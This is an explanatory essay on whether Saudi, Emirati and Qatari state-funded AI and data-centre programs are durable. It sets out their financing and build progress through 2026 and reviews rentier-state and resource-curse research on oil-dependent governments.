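# Rentier state politics and the durability of Gulf national AI programs

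## What have the Gulf states committed to on AI, and who pays?

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar are spending oil and gas income on artificial intelligence. Their governments have founded national AI companies, started some of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States and bought shares in American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All three are monarchies. Together with Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain, they form the Gulf Cooperation Council, whose members are the Gulf states.

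Economists call most of this income rent, meaning money a government receives from selling a resource, such as oil, or a position, with little labour by its own citizens. A rentier state lives mainly on rent from abroad, which it distributes, and so needs little tax from its citizens. Its government can put billions into a new industry quickly, because no elected legislature has to approve the spending, and can withdraw the money just as quickly. American companies that plan to run their models in the Gulf, and officials in Washington who want to keep the chips there from China, therefore need to know whether these programs would survive several bad years.

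### Why three programs and not six

The Gulf's most substantial and top-down AI programs are in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the UAE's oil, according to Justin Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. Wealth explains only part of the difference. Alexander estimates that the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait have far more state savings and oil and gas reserves per citizen than Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain, yet Saudi Arabia has one of the big programs and Kuwait does not.

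Alexander attributes the difference to how much attention rulers give AI, citing Kuwait, which had resources like its neighbours' but no national AI strategy until 2024. This explanation is a little circular, since the main sign that a ruler cares about AI is an AI program. Kuwait's long disputes between the cabinet and the elected parliament, which the emir suspended in 2024, may have mattered as much. But if a program does start because a ruler is interested, it could stop if the ruler loses interest.

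The other three states take part on a smaller scale. Bahrain adopted a "Cloud First" policy in 2017 and got the region's first large Amazon cloud centre in 2019. Oman bought a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) joined the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Electrical capacity is the usual measure of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips inside a data centre. By comparison, the whole Gulf had about 1 GW of data centres installed or under construction at the end of 2024, most of it for ordinary cloud services.

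### The institutions and their owners

In 2017 the UAE became the first Gulf state to launch a national AI strategy, and it appointed Omar bin Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI. In 2019 it founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi.

Companies close to Abu Dhabi's ruling family handle the commercial side. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, formed G42 in 2018. G42 develops language models and data centres, and Microsoft bought $1.5 billion of its shares in 2024. According to Alexander, when the sums became too large for a private company, G42 joined Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, to create MGX, an investment company with a target portfolio of $100 billion. MGX holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and co-founded Stargate,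 the OpenAI-led project to build data centres in the United States. G42 and MGX together own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centres.

The largest single commitment is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, a 5 GW site covering ten square miles that the presidents of both countries unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and operates it with American companies, and the computing power is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.) The UAE is therefore hosting capacity mainly for American firms to sell. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center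 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for advanced chips.

Saudi Arabia set up the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a regulator and development agency, in 2019. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign fund of about $900 billion, launched Humain, the national AI company, in May 2025, just before President Trump's visit. Humain took over ALLaM, SDAIA's Arabic language model. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the technology arm of Aramco, the state oil company (Martin, 2026, *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*). Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving PIF with 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*). Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing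 assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*).

Humain also invests abroad. It has put $3 billion into xAI and plans a $10 billion venture fund, whose recipients must either do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or base staff in the kingdom.

Qatar came last, launching Qai, a national AI infrastructure company, only in December 2025 through its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). It had founded a national AI centre soon after the UAE's strategy appeared, and QIA had bought shares in xAI and Anthropic. Qai immediately announced a $20 billion joint venture with an AI infrastructure fund run by Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. Alexander infers "several GW" of capacity from this, which looks generous. At Alexander's own estimate of $10–20 billion or more per gigawatt, $20 billion would pay for one or two gigawatts.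 At the price of Stargate UAE, it would pay for two-thirds of a gigawatt.

### Seven advantages, several of them oil

Alexander lists seven strengths of the Gulf states in AI: committed leaders, surplus capital, cheap energy, foreign and local talent, location, an easy business climate and good relations with many powers. The evidence for some of these is strong. The Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, equal to 13% of their combined output, and their sovereign funds manage more than $5 trillion. A recent Saudi solar project will sell power at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Abu Dhabi is building a 5.2 GW solar plant with a giant battery, which was meant to make hydrogen for export but will now mainly power data centres. Heat offsets part of the energy advantage, since Gulf data centres draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against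 a world average of 1.54.

The case is more mixed on workforce and location. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, well above their share of population but still small. The region sits on undersea cables that carry about a fifth of global data, so a data centre there can answer users in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia with less delay than one in America. The shorter delay helps when serving a finished model to customers but makes no difference to training one. On business conditions, a 2025 ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, placed the UAE fifth and Qatar ninth among 69 economies. Foreigners may now own companies outright in many sectors.

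Several of the seven advantages depend on oil and gas. Surplus capital is saved oil and gas income, and cheap electricity comes mostly from domestic gas that the state sells to power stations below market price. Alexander traces even the habit of fast central decisions to dependence on a volatile resource, and concedes that this habit lets a few officials and royals put money into unproductive projects or abruptly reverse a policy. A long fall in hydrocarbon income would therefore weaken several of the advantages together.

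Alexander finished the first draft in late February 2026, days before the war with Iran, and later added a final section on the war. The paper still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. The Gulf's location at the crossroads of three continents looks worse than it did in the draft, though, because the region is within range of Iranian missiles.

### How oil income reaches a data centre

The money starts with a state oil or gas company (Aramco in Saudi Arabia, ADNOC in Abu Dhabi, QatarEnergy in Qatar), which sells abroad and pays the government royalties, taxes and dividends. The government spends this on salaries, subsidies and defence, and puts some of what remains into a sovereign fund, which also earns returns on older investments and can borrow. The fund sets up a national AI company and gives it capital. The AI company finds a foreign partner, usually American, to supply chips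 or rent the computing capacity, and borrows most of the remaining cost against the partner's contract.

The last step is meant to supply most of the money. Amin told Martin that the goal was 30% from shareholders and 70% from third parties, and that Humain was "not there yet". *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports a similar mix in the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's estimate for the whole kingdom: up to $42 billion of project capital by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, if Saudi Arabia delivers about half of the data centres it has announced. Amin said lenders first ask who will buy the computing power and on what terms, so Humain paces its building to its customer contracts. Oil money provides the smaller share, but the borrowing depends on it. A shortage of oil money would therefore slow a project, as would the loss of a large foreign customer.

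Aramco's purchase of Humain shares sends oil income directly to the AI company, bypassing the treasury and PIF, at a time when PIF wants its companies to rely less on its money. Abu Dhabi has more room to spend than Saudi Arabia. Its funds collect dividends and sale proceeds every year whatever the price of oil, and the largest, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, has around $1.2 trillion for a small citizen population.

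### The 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf neighbours that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send part of their oil through pipelines that bypass the strait, but Qatar has no other route for its gas. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP*, reports that 16 missiles hit Dubai's airport, that its passenger numbers fell by 31% in the first half of the year, and that Saudi Arabia held its main technology conference four months late. In the autumn the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, launched strikes on Saudi Arabia.

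### Announced, financed, built, operating

The headline numbers for these programs are mostly announcements, and the same company can have several. For Humain, 1.9 GW, 3 GW and 6.6 GW are all in circulation. The lowest and highest come from a single interview that Amin gave the *Financial Times* in May 2025, when Humain had just launched. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM summarised the target as 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion. A month later, at an event held by the chipmaker AMD, Amin gave 1.9 GW and 6 GW for the same two years as targets for Humain's joint venture with AMD, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034*. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* gives the same pair as the plan for Humain as a whole. By October 2025 the figure was "approximately 6 gigawatts", according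 to Saba and Ramadan's (2025) *Saudi AI firm Humain unveils 6 gigawatt data centre plan*. The change from 6.6 to 6 looks like rounding.

Humain's 2030 target of 3 GW replaces an earlier one of 1.9 GW. In early September 2026 Amin told Martin that Humain had declared "a build towards 3 gigawatts", without naming a year. Two days later Hancock still reported a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. By November, coverage of the Aramco purchase gave 3 GW as the 2030 target. Humain thus raised its 2030 target by more than half before the end of a war year, while its 2034 figure stayed roughly the same.

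Financing lags well behind. Amin's rule of thumb is $11–12 million per megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt), so 3 GW would cost $33–36 billion. That probably leaves out many of the chips, because Humain's largest customers buy their own. The financing includes Aramco's $2.6 billion, a $3 billion commitment that Amin attributes to the investment firm Blackstone, and $667 million from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Together these would cover less than a fifth of that cost, not counting whatever PIF has paid in.

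According to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), the infrastructure fund's January 2026 document with Humain was a framework for up to $1.2 billion, for 250 MW of capacity. The two sides signed the first actual financing ten months later, for a little over half that amount. Alexander describes the full $1.2 billion as provided in January.

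Humain's data centre projects are at the stage of contracts and early works. By the start of September, it had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast with DataVolt, a Saudi developer (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In late August, it enlarged another contract from 50 MW to 250 MW, to be built in phases (Asharq Al-Awsat, *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*, 2026). It has also chosen an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus, on terms that bring the contractor in early, usually before the design is final (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). A further 100 MW site in Riyadh, worth about $1 billion, was still out to tender in October (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

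Customer deals include 250 MW for Together AI, an American cloud company, and up to 50 MW for Amazon by 2028. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports 84 MW with Nvidia, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer. These figures should not all be added together, because a loan, a building contract and a customer agreement can all concern the same hall. For example, the 500 MW for xAI appears in Alexander's list of partnerships from 2025 and again among the deals of September 2026, as a plan that starts at 50 MW.

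Humain's current operating capacity is unclear. In August 2025 it expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW at first, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). The 467 MW often cited in stories about Humain is the official total for all data centres in Saudi Arabia in early 2026.

Abu Dhabi is further along, though its first step is smaller. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW was due in 2026, and G42's Khazna has finished the two buildings that will hold it. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, the testing done before customers can use it. Only the buildings for the 200 MW are complete, although a picture caption in Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*, published on 8 December, calls the campus's first phase complete. The original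 announcement defined phase one as the full 1 GW.

The other 4 GW may be built elsewhere. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was reworking the campus because of the war, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was going as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final design, or how much time and money the changes would add.

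The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Program | Announced | Financed | Built | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus (G42 and American partners) | 5 GW, of which 1 GW is Stargate UAE | Price of the 1 GW is $30 billion; split between owners and lenders unclear | Two buildings for the first 200 MW | None confirmed; 200 MW entering commissioning |
| Humain (PIF 51%, Aramco 49%) | 3 GW by 2030; 6 to 6.6 GW by 2034 | $2.6 billion from Aramco, due during 2026; $667 million signed with the National Infrastructure Fund; $3 billion commitment from Blackstone | First 100 MW at Oxagon under construction; other sites under contract or out to tender | No reliable figure |
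| Qai (QIA) | $20 billion venture with Brookfield | Unclear | No figure | No figure |

### Three tests of a durable commitment

A ruler who faces no election and no independent court can promise 6 GW and build only 1 GW with few consequences. This makes the ruler's promises hard to believe, which political economists call a commitment problem. Announcements are therefore weak evidence of commitment. Better evidence is how a program fares after it loses something it relies on. A commitment is durable if the program keeps its funding and keeps building after income falls, its sponsor loses power, or a foreign supplier withdraws.

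A fall in income is the easiest of these to observe, though the war makes it harder to judge. Closing a strait cuts the volume a country can sell but raises the price of what it still exports, and Alexander thinks some Gulf treasuries could even gain. The signs to look for are cancelled contracts and idle sites. A program that replaces state money with borrowed money has not failed, but it now has to satisfy its lenders.

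No Gulf AI program has yet lost the person who launched it, so evidence on how the programs would fare under a new sponsor has to come from other projects and earlier successions. The programs clearly depend on their sponsors. G42 is Sheikh Tahnoon's company. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, chairs PIF, and when Martin asked whether Humain would raise its building target, Amin said it would speed up if "His Royal Highness" asked.

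The most important foreign supply these programs could lose is American chips, which both G42 and Humain buy under export rules that Washington can change. It is unclear whether a program that lost them could continue with other hardware and other models, or at what scale. Amin already describes freely downloadable models as Humain's insurance against "whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way".

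These pressures can also occur together, because the less oil money Humain has, the more it needs outside lenders. The lenders want it to have signed customers, and many of those customers are American.

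## What does research on rentier states and the resource curse say about governments that live on oil?

No Gulf AI program is old enough to have survived a long slump, but governments have lived on oil for decades, and economists and political scientists have studied how they behave. Research on the rentier state, mostly by specialists on the Middle East, covers the politics of living on rent. Research on the resource curse, the claim that dependence on oil or minerals tends to harm growth, institutions or democracy, compares large numbers of countries statistically. Most of this research is about whether oil keeps a regime in power. There is much less evidence on whether oil also keeps a regime's projects going.

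### What makes a state a rentier state

In the early twentieth century, economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. According to the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Mahdavy meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Little more appeared on the subject until 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*.

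In his own chapter, Beblawi (1987), *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions:

1. Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy has some rent, so this is a matter of judgment.
2. The rent comes from abroad. Rent that citizens pay one another needs a productive economy behind it, while foreign rent can support a country that produces little.
3. Only a few people generate the rent, and the rest distribute it or spend it. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state if most of its people work for the income.
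4. The government is the main recipient.

The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four criteria. By Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3% of their workers produced and distributed the oil, which supplied over 90% of government revenue and at least 95% of exports.

Beblawi argues that citizens who pay almost no tax demand much less say in government. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the result as an "authoritarian bargain", in which the state provides welfare, jobs and security and citizens stay out of politics. Luciani distinguishes production states, which have to tax their people's output, from allocation states, which hand out income received from elsewhere.

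Beblawi also described how the money reached people. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler began buying land from prominent families at prices far above its value, and Qatar and the UAE later copied him. Nearly every citizen who wanted a government job could expect one. Foreign companies had to sell through local agents, and foreign workers needed a local sponsor, who took a share of their earnings. Governments also awarded contracts as favours, and Beblawi cites a report that a prince who headed a ministry could take a share of its spending on major projects. A big construction program in such a system rewards its contractors and agents even if nobody needs the finished building.

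Beblawi thought all this produced a "rentier mentality", in which people no longer connect income with work or risk. He presented this as an assumption and did not test it. No one could have tested the political claim on the Gulf alone, because its states were monarchies before they had oil.

### Ross's test across 113 countries

Ross tested whether oil is associated with less democracy after controlling for other explanations. Virtually all Middle Eastern governments had been authoritarian since independence, so he needed cases from elsewhere. His data include 2,183 country-year observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997.

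Ross scored every country from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and measured its reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by gross domestic product (GDP). He then estimated how strongly oil reliance predicted the score five years later, holding constant income per person, the Muslim share of the population, whether the country was a rich Western democracy, the calendar year and the country's earlier score. Because he controlled for the earlier score, the estimate concerns change over those five years.

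Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowered a country's predicted democracy score by about 0.035 points. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports came to 46% of GDP in 1995, would lose about 1.5 points out of 10. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and farm goods did not. Oil also lowered the score more in poor countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people finds a field worth $10 billion a year. It loses 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

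One of Ross's extra checks matters more for the Gulf than his main result. When he added an indicator for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, and location on the peninsula by itself lowered the democracy score by 3.7 points. The smaller estimate implies that oil lowers Kuwait's score by only about 0.6 points. The effects of oil and location cannot be cleanly separated statistically, because reliance on oil is highest on the peninsula. But the result is consistent with much of the Gulf's authoritarianism coming from its own history.

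Ross tested three mechanisms. One was the rentier effect, in which a government uses oil money to relieve pressure for a say in how it rules. It taxes lightly, spends on patronage, and keeps business groups and associations from becoming independent of the state. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adding taxation to the model shrank the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 17%. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which Ross took to mean that people react to a tax rise at once or not at all. Adding government consumption, his measure of patronage, shrank the oil estimate by only 7%, but the effect of consumption lasted. Adding the overall size of government, his indirect measure of whether independent groups can form, left the oil estimate unchanged. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, had already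 doubted the argument about taxes, writing that harsh taxation in the region had led to revolts but never to pressure for democracy.

Under the repression effect, oil pays for soldiers and police who suppress the public. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not employ more soldiers, and military spending explained about 6% of the estimated effect of oil. Ethnic tension did not account for the higher spending.

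The modernisation effect is the idea that oil makes a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that gave workers elsewhere skills and bargaining power. Countries with more people in those jobs were mostly more democratic, but Ross found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of them. Schooling, life expectancy and urbanisation made no measurable difference. He called the tests of all three mechanisms suggestive. None of the measures accounted for more than about a sixth of oil's estimated effect on democracy, so most of that effect remains unexplained.

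### Two centuries of data, and a reply

Ross reported in a footnote to his article that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each country with itself over time. This later became the main objection to the article.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that comparisons between countries cannot show that oil causes autocracy, because an older feature of a country, such as weak institutions, may have produced both its dependence on oil and its dictatorship. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and plotted resource income against democracy over time for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. The two moved in opposite directions in eight countries, as the resource curse would predict, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.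 Their statistical models, which included fixed effects for country and year, showed no sign of a curse either.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen replied using the same data and models. They pointed out that for most of those two centuries hardly any country produced oil. No country earned as much as $100 per person from it before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced new contracts on the companies. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil keeps rulers in power by giving them money, the effect should start about then.

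Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often if "oil producer" means a country earning at least $500 per person from oil. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change around 1980, Haber and Menaldo's own model produced a resource curse, even with the fixed effects still included.

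They also found a flaw in the country-by-country graphs. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which Haber and Menaldo counted as evidence against the resource curse. But countries without oil became much more democratic over the same years, so judging the effect of oil requires comparing the two groups.

Andersen and Ross's reply is convincing on timing, and the later period is the relevant one for the Gulf, where governments now own the oil companies. But the effect it finds is not large. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Oil explains perhaps 3 to 4.5% of the changes in democracy within the countries it affects. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because they lack reliable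 data on it.

These studies are about regimes, and a regime can last for decades while it replaces its ministers, plans and favoured companies. A low chance of democracy in Saudi Arabia is therefore only indirect evidence about whether Humain will last.

### Oil and growth

The geographer Richard Auty used the phrase "resource curse" in print in 1993, and the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner made it popular with a 1995 paper on growth. They found that countries whose exports of fuels, minerals and farm goods were larger relative to their economies at the start of the 1970s tended to grow more slowly over the next two decades.

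*White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2002) cites an estimate that GDP per person in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, fell by an average of 1.3% a year between 1965 and 1998. Fast population growth accounts for part of the fall. The exporters invested much of their oil income but chose projects badly. Six oil-exporting countries that the economist Alan Gelb studied invested about half of their windfall at home. In Nigeria, public investment rose from 3.6% of the economy outside mining in 1970 to 29.5% in 1976. Venezuela stopped growing in 1979 despite the largest investment program in its history.

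In 2006, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Torvik proposed an explanation for why some resource-rich countries escaped the resource curse. They argued that resource income draws talented people into business where institutions protect producers, and into grabbing a share of state income where institutions reward that instead. In their statistical tests, resource wealth was associated with slow growth mainly in countries with poor institutions. That would help to explain why Norway and Botswana escaped, and it shifts attention from how much oil a country has to who can get at the money.

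In 2008, Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte challenged the use of resource dependence as a measure. Dependence, meaning resource exports relative to the economy, is different from abundance, meaning how much a country has. Suppose two countries have the same amount of oil and each exports $20 billion of it. One has $40 billion of other output and the other has $400 billion, so oil makes up a third of the first economy and about 5% of the second. If bad government or war kept the first country's other industries small, those problems caused its dependence. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises their results as showing that abundance went with faster growth and better institutions, while conflict and poor institutions led to dependence.

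Abundance is a flawed measure too, because a country's known oil depends on how much has been spent looking for it. Andersen and Ross note that rich democracies invest far more in extraction than other countries, so good government can also raise a country's oil figures. The Gulf states score high on both measures. Research on growth therefore offers no firm forecast for them, only a warning that a government with a lot of money and little scrutiny can invest heavily and get little in return.

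### Promises that nobody can enforce

The commitment problem that makes a ruler's announcements weak evidence also affects investors. They invest in a country because its government has promised certain terms, but once they can't easily withdraw their money, the government has less reason to keep its promise. Investors who expect the government to break its promise stay away or demand a higher return, which hurts the government too.

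The Gulf nationalisations of the 1970s are an example. Western companies had found the oil and built the wells, pipelines and terminals under long concessions. The economist Edith Penrose, whom Andersen and Ross quote, wrote in 1976 that governments had repeatedly renegotiated these concessions, "invariably in favour of the countries". Qatar and the UAE set up state companies to run what they had taken over.

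A data centre is a less tempting target for seizure than an oil well. A well keeps producing after its builder has left, while AI chips go out of date within a few years and the owner needs the foreign supplier to replace them. A foreign firm in the Gulf today therefore has some leverage over its host that oil companies had lost by the 1970s, and that citizens and officials lack when the ruler promises them something.

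Rulers who don't answer to courts or voters can still make a promise believable by ensuring that they would lose if they broke it. Robinson and Torvik's 2005 model shows how this can lead to deliberate waste.

### Why a politician might prefer a wasteful project

Robinson and Torvik define a white elephant as an investment that costs society more than it returns. Some of their examples come from Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah in the 1960s. One scheme would have sent hides more than 500 miles south to a tannery, the leather 200 miles back north to a shoe factory, and the shoes south again to be sold. The government also planned a mango cannery in a district whose only mangoes grew on a few trees scattered in the bush. Officials had noted the shortage in a government report a year before construction, so incompetence is a poor explanation.

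The model has two politicians, each with a group of supporters that makes up half the voters. The incumbent starts projects before an election, and the winner decides afterwards whether to keep them running. Both politicians value their own income most, but give their supporters' income a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a dollar of a supporter's income is worth 50 cents to the politician.

Voters in this setting ignore promises of cash. They know that after the election the winner will value a dollar he keeps more than a dollar he gives away, so he will keep it.

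A project is different, because the winner can have an interest in continuing it. Let P be its profit over the term after the election, excluding construction costs, which nobody can recover. Let G be what it adds to the incomes of the incumbent's supporters over the same term, through jobs and higher local wages. The incumbent will keep it running if P + αG is at least zero. His rival, who gives no weight to those supporters, will keep it running only if P is at least zero.

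Suppose two projects, one sound and one wasteful, each cost $100 million to start and add $40 million to supporters' incomes, a gain the incumbent values at $20 million (the figures are illustrative but fit the model's equations).

| | Sound project | Wasteful project |
|---|---|---|
| Profit once built (P) | $200 million | –$10 million |
| Value to the incumbent of running it (P + αG) | $220 million | $10 million |
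| Value to the rival of running it (P) | $200 million | –$10 million |
| Who would keep it running | Both | Only the incumbent |
| Effect on the supporters' vote | None | They need the incumbent to win |

The sound project wins the incumbent no votes, because supporters get their $40 million whoever is elected. The wasteful project gives them a reason to vote for him. Suppose it raises his chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

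The incumbent then compares what each project is worth to him. The sound one costs $100 million and brings him $200 million if he wins, which has a 50% chance. It also gives him $20 million of satisfaction from his supporters' gains whether or not he wins, so its expected net value to him is $20 million. The wasteful one also costs $100 million, but it raises his chance of winning to 60% and brings him only $10 million if he wins, an expected loss of $94 million before counting the value of staying in office. If another term is worth more than $1.14 billion to him, the extra ten percentage points are worth more than the $114 million difference between the projects, and he builds the wasteful one. Society loses $30 million on that project, whereas it would have gained $180 million from the sound one, after allowing for what the workers would have produced elsewhere.

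More oil makes holding office more valuable. Robinson and Torvik use this to explain why politicians in countries with large oil rents started so many bad projects.

Gulf rulers face no such election, so the model's results about votes do not apply to them directly. A ruler does need the support of relatives, officials and business families, and could bind them to himself in a similar way, though this extends the model and is not one of its results. The two conditions for keeping a project running apply whenever one decision-maker replaces another, with or without an election. They suggest that a new sponsor would keep any project that covers its running costs, even if it will never earn back the cost of building it. A finished data centre with paying customers probably qualifies, but a half-built one does so only if it would earn more than the remaining cost of finishing it. The survival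 of a national language model that few people pay for depends more on who is in charge.

State companies can also survive because governments find it hard to let them fail. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. A firm that expects a rescue has less reason to control its costs. Robinson and Torvik (2009) treat it as one of the central puzzles about inefficient state enterprise. A company's survival is therefore not by itself a sign that its plan was sound. Some Gulf state companies, however, have become profitable and well run.

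### Revising the theory for the Gulf

Gulf specialists have found that the older theory, in which the state hands out money and the public keeps quiet, is not quite right about either the state or the public.

In *The Political Economy of Oil States* (1999), Gwenn Okruhlik disputes the idea that oil wealth keeps the public quiet. She argues that it has no fixed political result and that governments often create their own opponents by favoring some regions, families or sects when they spend it. She faults rentier state theory for putting economic structure ahead of political choice. Events since then support her. In 2011 Bahrain, one of the less wealthy Gulf monarchies, put down a mass uprising with help from Saudi and Emirati forces, and the Saudi government announced large new spending on housing and public jobs. Oil money alone had not guaranteed political calm in either country, and the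 Saudi response shows that citizens can get something from a government they cannot vote out.

*Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States of the Gulf*, by Matthew Gray, revises the original theory, which in Gray's summary holds that rent gives the state autonomy from society by letting it buy off pressure. Gray accepts that rent still shapes Gulf politics, but describes a newer form of rentierism in which the state remains undemocratic yet responds to what citizens want. The state also plans for the long term, opens parts of its economy to the world and runs state companies on commercial lines. An AI company owned by a sovereign fund and selling to foreign customers fits this description well. Gray's account explains why such a company would appear, but it is less useful for predicting whether the company would last, since a government that responds to citizens may have to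 choose between their salaries and its long-term plans.

The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla went further in 2024, arguing that the Gulf is now "post-rentier" because oil matters less, governments have introduced taxes, and the region has four of the world's largest sovereign funds. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (2026), the economist Ziad Daoud disputes each point.

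Daoud uses the oil price a country needs to cover its imports and the money foreign workers send home. For the Gulf as a whole, that price rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 in 2024. The fiscal break-even price, at which a government's budget balances, also rose for the region, with increases in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain and decreases in the UAE, Qatar and Oman. By this measure, Saudi Arabia is the only one of the three states with large AI programs whose budget has become more reliant on oil.

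Taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5% of GDP, compared with about 25% in rich countries. Kuwait and Qatar have not introduced the value-added tax that all six governments agreed on, and Oman has delayed its income tax from 2022 or 2023 to 2028 and will apply it only to high earners. Governments have also been careful about whom they charge. Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices only for foreigners, and Mohammed bin Salman presented Saudi taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens. This caution is evidence of bargaining, since rulers who could ignore their citizens would not need it.

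Daoud argues that sovereign funds' income from foreign investments fits the definition of rent just as oil income does, because it comes from abroad, takes little local labour and goes to the government. A fund can therefore free a government from the oil price without making it depend on its taxpayers. Whether income from renting out computing power would also count as rent depends on the economics of data centres.

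Adeel Malik's *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (2017) likewise argues for moving the discussion from oil to rent in general and to relations between business and the state. Daoud concludes from his version of the argument that plans to build a productive economy will probably fail if they leave patronage untouched, because those who benefit from it will resist. He also concludes that the Gulf monarchies probably won't collapse after oil, because the region has been good at finding new rents.

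### Stable because nobody votes, or fragile because nothing binds

For a program that needs steady money for ten or twenty years, the absence of elections can point either way.

A long hold on power could be an advantage for Gulf AI programs. A democratic government may lose office every four or five years to a party that campaigned against its projects, while a Gulf ruler can expect to still be in power when the data centres open. Oil makes that more likely, if Andersen and Ross are right about the period since 1980. They also note that most oil-rich states use savings funds and borrowing to smooth their spending, so a bad year for oil need not force budget cuts. On this view, the programs should continue through a fall in income and slow down only if it lasts long enough to drain the funds.

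The opposite prediction is that these programs are fragile, because a ruler who can freely announce 6 GW of data center capacity can just as freely cancel it. Much of a program's support may come from contractors and officials whose benefits depend on one sponsor, and his successor would have his own people to reward. Citizens also have a stronger claim on oil money than any technology company, because the state gives them salaries and subsidies in return for accepting its rule. A Saudi teacher, for example, would notice a pay cut far more than a delay at Oxagon.

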